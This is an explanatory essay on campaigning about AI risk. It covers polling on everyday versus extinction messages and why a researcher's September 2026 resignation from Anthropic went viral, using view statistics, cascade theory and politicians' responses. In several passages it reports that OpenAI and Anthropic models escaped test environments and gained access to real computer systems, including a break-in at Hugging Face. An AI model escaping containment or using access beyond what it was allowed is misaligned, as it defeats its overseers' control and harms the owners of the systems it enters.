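Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with everyday harms and turn the resulting public pressure into rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. After the teenage suicides, for example, a legislature might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. They compare this strategy to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda.

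Skeptics counter that legislators will fix the problem people complained about and then stop. An age limit on chatbots might protect children, but it would not prevent a superintelligence from escaping human control. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns could stall after winning such measures, or after winning symbolic bans that calm the public. They also fear that AI companies could portray the campaigns as a moral panic. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which gives the skeptics some support, though he might have vetoed SB 1047 even without the deepfake bills.

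The rule a campaign asks for affects how well prepared a regulator would be for other risks from AI. To test whether a chatbot encourages suicide, a regulator needs expert staff, access to unreleased models and the power to delay a product. The same regulator could later test whether a model evades human control. An age limit would not provide the staff, the access or the power to delay. Testing before release would still not cover an accident during a company's own tests, which is when OpenAI's models escaped.

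The public seems willing to support rules against extreme dangers when offered them. In AIPI's poll, 78% preferred mandatory safeguards, which the pollsters described as having to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, to no regulation. Asked to choose between those safeguards and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, 66% chose the safeguards and 21% the ban, but 63% preferred the ban to no regulation. Campaigners who want development to stop, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, can therefore claim majority support only if the alternative is no regulation.

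A campaigner could follow the order Engagious used and ask for rules on severe risks after talking about jobs and children. The audience may be receptive, because Travis M. found that people who were more worried about one AI harm tended to be more worried about the others. But listeners may wonder why someone campaigning about lost jobs wants an emergency shutdown switch. The Engagious script avoided this problem by naming the threat to humans before making any request.

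### What people have done after extinction warnings

The clearest action so far is signing letters. The 2025 call to ban superintelligence has about four times as many signatures as the 2023 pause letter. Some people will therefore act on such warnings, though signing takes only a minute. Nobody ran a matching campaign about jobs, so the totals can't show which message works better. None of the AI message tests recorded donations, although Trippenbach and colleagues suggest donations and membership records as better measures than web searches.

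The record on legislation is thin. The pause letter did not produce a pause, and SB 1047 failed. These failures don't show that extinction warnings are useless, because companies lobbied against regulation and most bills fail whatever their supporters say. The political response of September 2026 was much larger, but it followed a warning, a resignation and a serious incident.

Votes are even harder to connect to a message. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI safeguards, but a voter can prefer such a candidate and still choose the opponent because of health care or prices. Similarly, AIPI found that 84% agreed with a statement about losing control of AI, but the statement said both that the risk is serious and that Congress should address it, and agreeing didn't commit respondents to any action.

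A campaign group with a large mailing list could measure action directly. It could randomly send each person a message about jobs, a message about extinction or an account of the Hugging Face incident, all with the same petition, and count the signatures for each. If about 2% of people normally sign, the group would need roughly 3,900 people per message to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Six months later, it could ask everyone to phone their representative and check whether people who signed after the extinction message were more likely to call than those who signed after the jobs message.

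## Why one resignation in September 2026 reached a mass audience

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI might kill everyone. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Better-known researchers had been giving similar warnings since 2023 to much smaller audiences.

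### The posts and the replies

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counts seven posts. Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030.

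Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

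Evan Hubinger backed Coxon the same evening, replying about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in X's post numbers. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Their claims differed slightly, because Coxon gave a date but no probability, while Hubinger's estimate covers the years to 2036. Anyone who combined the two would have come away with a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither man had stated.

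Many people thought Hubinger's reply was a publicity blunder or marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Coxon had denied that his own warning was a "marketing stunt", and Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested. Marketing is also an unconvincing explanation for Hubinger's post, since few companies would advertise that they have no plan for controlling their future product. Calling the post a blunder is more plausible if that means only that it embarrassed Anthropic, though Hubinger may have expected that and posted anyway.

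Some people were angry with Anthropic because they took the warning at face value. The writer Cal Newport said in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the replies from Coxon's colleagues shocked him more than the resignation. Former employees had made such claims before, but Hubinger still worked at Anthropic. The company's spokesperson answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

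### The politicians

American politicians from both parties responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and he arranged a briefing for other senators. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, told Washington to "wake up", and that Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of the House on AI.

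In Britain, the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD calling for a treaty. The prime minister acknowledged that AI carried "risks", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop, and President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction.

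Several of the alarmed politicians had reached their position before the resignation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the next day that Sanders had recently proposed a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had joined a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who wanted binding rules on the most powerful AI. These politicians used the resignation to repeat their demands. It's hard to tell how many others changed their minds that week, and how many had already been worried and now felt safe to admit it.

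### How much further it went

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the reach of Coxon's resignation with that of two earlier ones. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026.

| Resignation | What the researcher wrote | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
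| Sharma, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | the companies are "gambling with our lives" | over 100 million within days, 169 million by 13 September |

Coxon drew about 28 times as many views as Leike in total, and at least a hundred times as many as Sharma at a similar stage. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen. One person can account for several views, and many people scroll past without reading. The Associated Press's "people" and Lichtenberg's "over 100 million accounts" therefore both overstate the audience.

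The Algorithmic Bridge counted more than 700,000 likes when Coxon's post had 140 million views, or about one like for every 200 views. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts for its million views, or about one repost for every 200 views. People usually like posts more readily than they repost them, so Sharma's audience may have been at least as responsive as Coxon's. These rates give no reason to think Coxon's words were a hundred times as compelling as Sharma's, though the comparison is rough because a small audience probably contains more people who already care about the subject.

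A fairly small advantage may have been enough to give Coxon his audience, because a slight increase in sharing can greatly increase a post's total views. Suppose a post starts with 100,000 views, and every 1,000 views lead to 900 more because some viewers share it. Those 900 lead to 810, and so on, for a total of 100,000/(1 − 0.9), or 1 million views. If every 1,000 views led to 999 more, an increase of 11%, the total would be 100 million, a hundred times as many.

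Coxon's wording may have helped his resignation reach a mass audience. He wrote that everyone might die, and roughly when. The line Lichtenberg quotes from Leike's post, which he calls "nearly identical", is about one company's priorities, and Sharma's doesn't name a danger. Plain wording can't be the whole explanation, though, since the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement used the word "extinction" and had hundreds of eminent signatories.

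### Confirmation from inside the company

One of Coxon's claims was about what his colleagues believed, so they could confirm it firsthand. Besides Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Because these colleagues had stayed at the company, their agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee.

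Hubinger's reply may have helped the post reach a mass audience. He replied so quickly that most of the 169 million views must have come afterwards, and Axios judged that his reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". But the post may already have been spreading fast. X could check this by comparing hourly views before and after the reply.

Serving employees had already spoken out in July, in the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which didn't mention extinction and got a much weaker political response. In September, employees who still had jobs to lose used the word "kill" for the first time.

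The four researchers' agreement is strong evidence that people at Anthropic fear extinction, but much weaker evidence that extinction is likely. They read the same papers and talk to one another every day, so their agreement is weaker evidence of the risk than it would be if they had studied the question separately.

### Escaped models and faster progress

Leike and Sharma resigned before the public had seen an AI system break into another company. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had left test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests to add safeguards. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

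These events made Coxon's warning more plausible to people who knew about them, but most participants in Engagious's focus groups that August hadn't heard of the break-in at Hugging Face. The incidents probably had more influence on journalists, politicians and heavy users of X, who then spread the warning to everyone else. News reports of the resignation mentioned the incidents, so many people may have learned of them and the warning at the same time.

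The July letter came out within weeks of the break-in but did not cause a similar stir, which suggests that incidents alone were not enough to reach a mass audience. They may still have been necessary.

### Electricity bills and data centers

Lichtenberg favors the explanation that Americans were already angry about AI for other reasons. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centers were not a political issue. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new construction. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centers rapidly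 was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates.

People's everyday worries about AI were often about electricity. A poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people for their greatest concern as AI improves. Higher electricity costs came first with 29%, followed by blackouts with 24% and lost jobs with 21%.

This explains the political response better than it explains the number of views. A senator whose voters already resent AI companies takes little risk by criticizing them, and politicians in both parties can do so because the resentment crosses party lines. It also fits the difference between Coxon and Leike, but it fits Sharma less well, because he resigned just as opinion was turning. American electricity rates can't explain why British politicians reacted.

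The explanation would be more convincing if politicians from places with disputed data centers had responded to Coxon more often than others from the same party. Nobody appears to have checked. A voter furious about an electricity bill may also share a post about extinction without believing it, because it makes AI companies look bad.

### Chance and two kinds of cascade

Luck probably played a large part in how far the post spread. It was Coxon's first post on X, and he had never spoken publicly about his fears, so he can't have had much of an audience. Other people had to share it, and X's ranking software had to keep showing it. If a few widely followed accounts had been offline that evening, the post might have stopped at a million views, as Sharma's did.

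Lichtenberg describes two ways a small early advantage can grow. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call one of them an *availability cascade*. It starts when someone voices a fear in a memorable form. People tend to judge a danger more likely when it comes to mind easily, so some listeners become more worried and repeat the fear. Journalists then report on the worry, which makes the fear even easier to remember, and more people repeat it. Belief in the danger can rise at each step without anyone learning anything new about AI. In a CBS News interview (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough..."*, 2026), Coxon said the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, an image nearly everyone can recall.

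In an *information cascade*, people copy others because they assume the others know something they don't. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse a warning. Each person has privately reached a conclusion that has a two-in-three chance of being right. They can also see what earlier people decided, but not why.

1. The first person follows their own conclusion, and so does the second.
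2. If those two agree, the third should join them even with a contrary private conclusion, because two conclusions outweigh one.
3. The fourth knows that the third would have joined either way, so the third person's choice tells them nothing. They also join, and so does everyone after them.

When people follow earlier endorsements instead of their own conclusions, a million endorsements can rest on what two people thought. If each person is right with probability 2/3, the first two are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next pair decides in the same way. The first pair to agree is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the crowd settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time. If a thousand people had each followed their own conclusion, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

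A true warning can spread as easily as a false one in both kinds of cascade, so neither the size of Coxon's audience nor the fact that the episode was a cascade shows whether he was right. People have to judge the warning by the reasons for it.

The information cascade explains September less well, because people on X could read Coxon's reasons as well as count his likes, and they could see that Trump disagreed. Hubinger and Marks were also reporting their own views rather than copying a crowd. The idea applies better to someone who knew nothing about AI, saw that the post had 700,000 likes and liked it too.

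### Reach and persuasion

The surveys show little sign that the post changed many minds, but they are poorly suited to detecting such a change. The share of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in daily life hardly changed between March and September. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better test, but it has no comparable result from before the resignation.

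YouGov described concerns about AI as "rising quickly" after its poll of 18–21 September. Some of that rise probably began before Coxon posted anything. Gallup had already found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

On some questions, few people were left to persuade. An earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults found that 75% were already concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. People's priorities had much more room to change. In the American poll that Jain reported in June 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely ranked at least two other issues higher. If Coxon's warning had changed priorities on a large scale, more people should have named AI when Gallup asked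 about the country's most important problem, but hardly anyone did.

Polls could easily have missed a smaller effect. If one American adult in five read the warning and one in ten of those changed their mind, national opinion would move by two percentage points, which is less than most polls can detect. A survey company could better detect such a shift by re-interviewing people it had questioned in August, asking whether they had seen the post, and comparing how answers had changed among those who had seen it and those who hadn't.

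### From September to December

The clearest change was in what the companies' leaders were willing to say. Within five days, Amodei had said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and called for slower development. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow its work, according to *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Altman and Musk then publicly supported Amodei's call.

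Coxon's resignation doesn't fully explain the statements by Altman, Pachocki and Amodei. Altman had talked about pacing AI in July, Pachocki had spoken the day before Coxon, and Amodei gave other reasons for his call. Coxon may mainly have made it awkward for them to wait.

paddo objected that Amodei had agreed with the whistleblower and then published a plan to keep building. Amodei would reply that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful competitors, which is the reasoning Coxon had rejected by resigning. Other critics, including David Sacks, suspected that Amodei's proposals served Anthropic's own interests.

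Legislation moved more slowly than public discussion. A week after the resignation, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and testing and said "we need to pump the brakes", as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports. In November Amodei was still setting out the law he wanted Congress to pass. Any such bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and 凤凰网 quotes Trump as saying that his worry was losing the AI race.

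Voters would have accepted more action on AI than Congress had taken. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But AI ranked far behind the economy and the cost of living in the midterm campaign that October.
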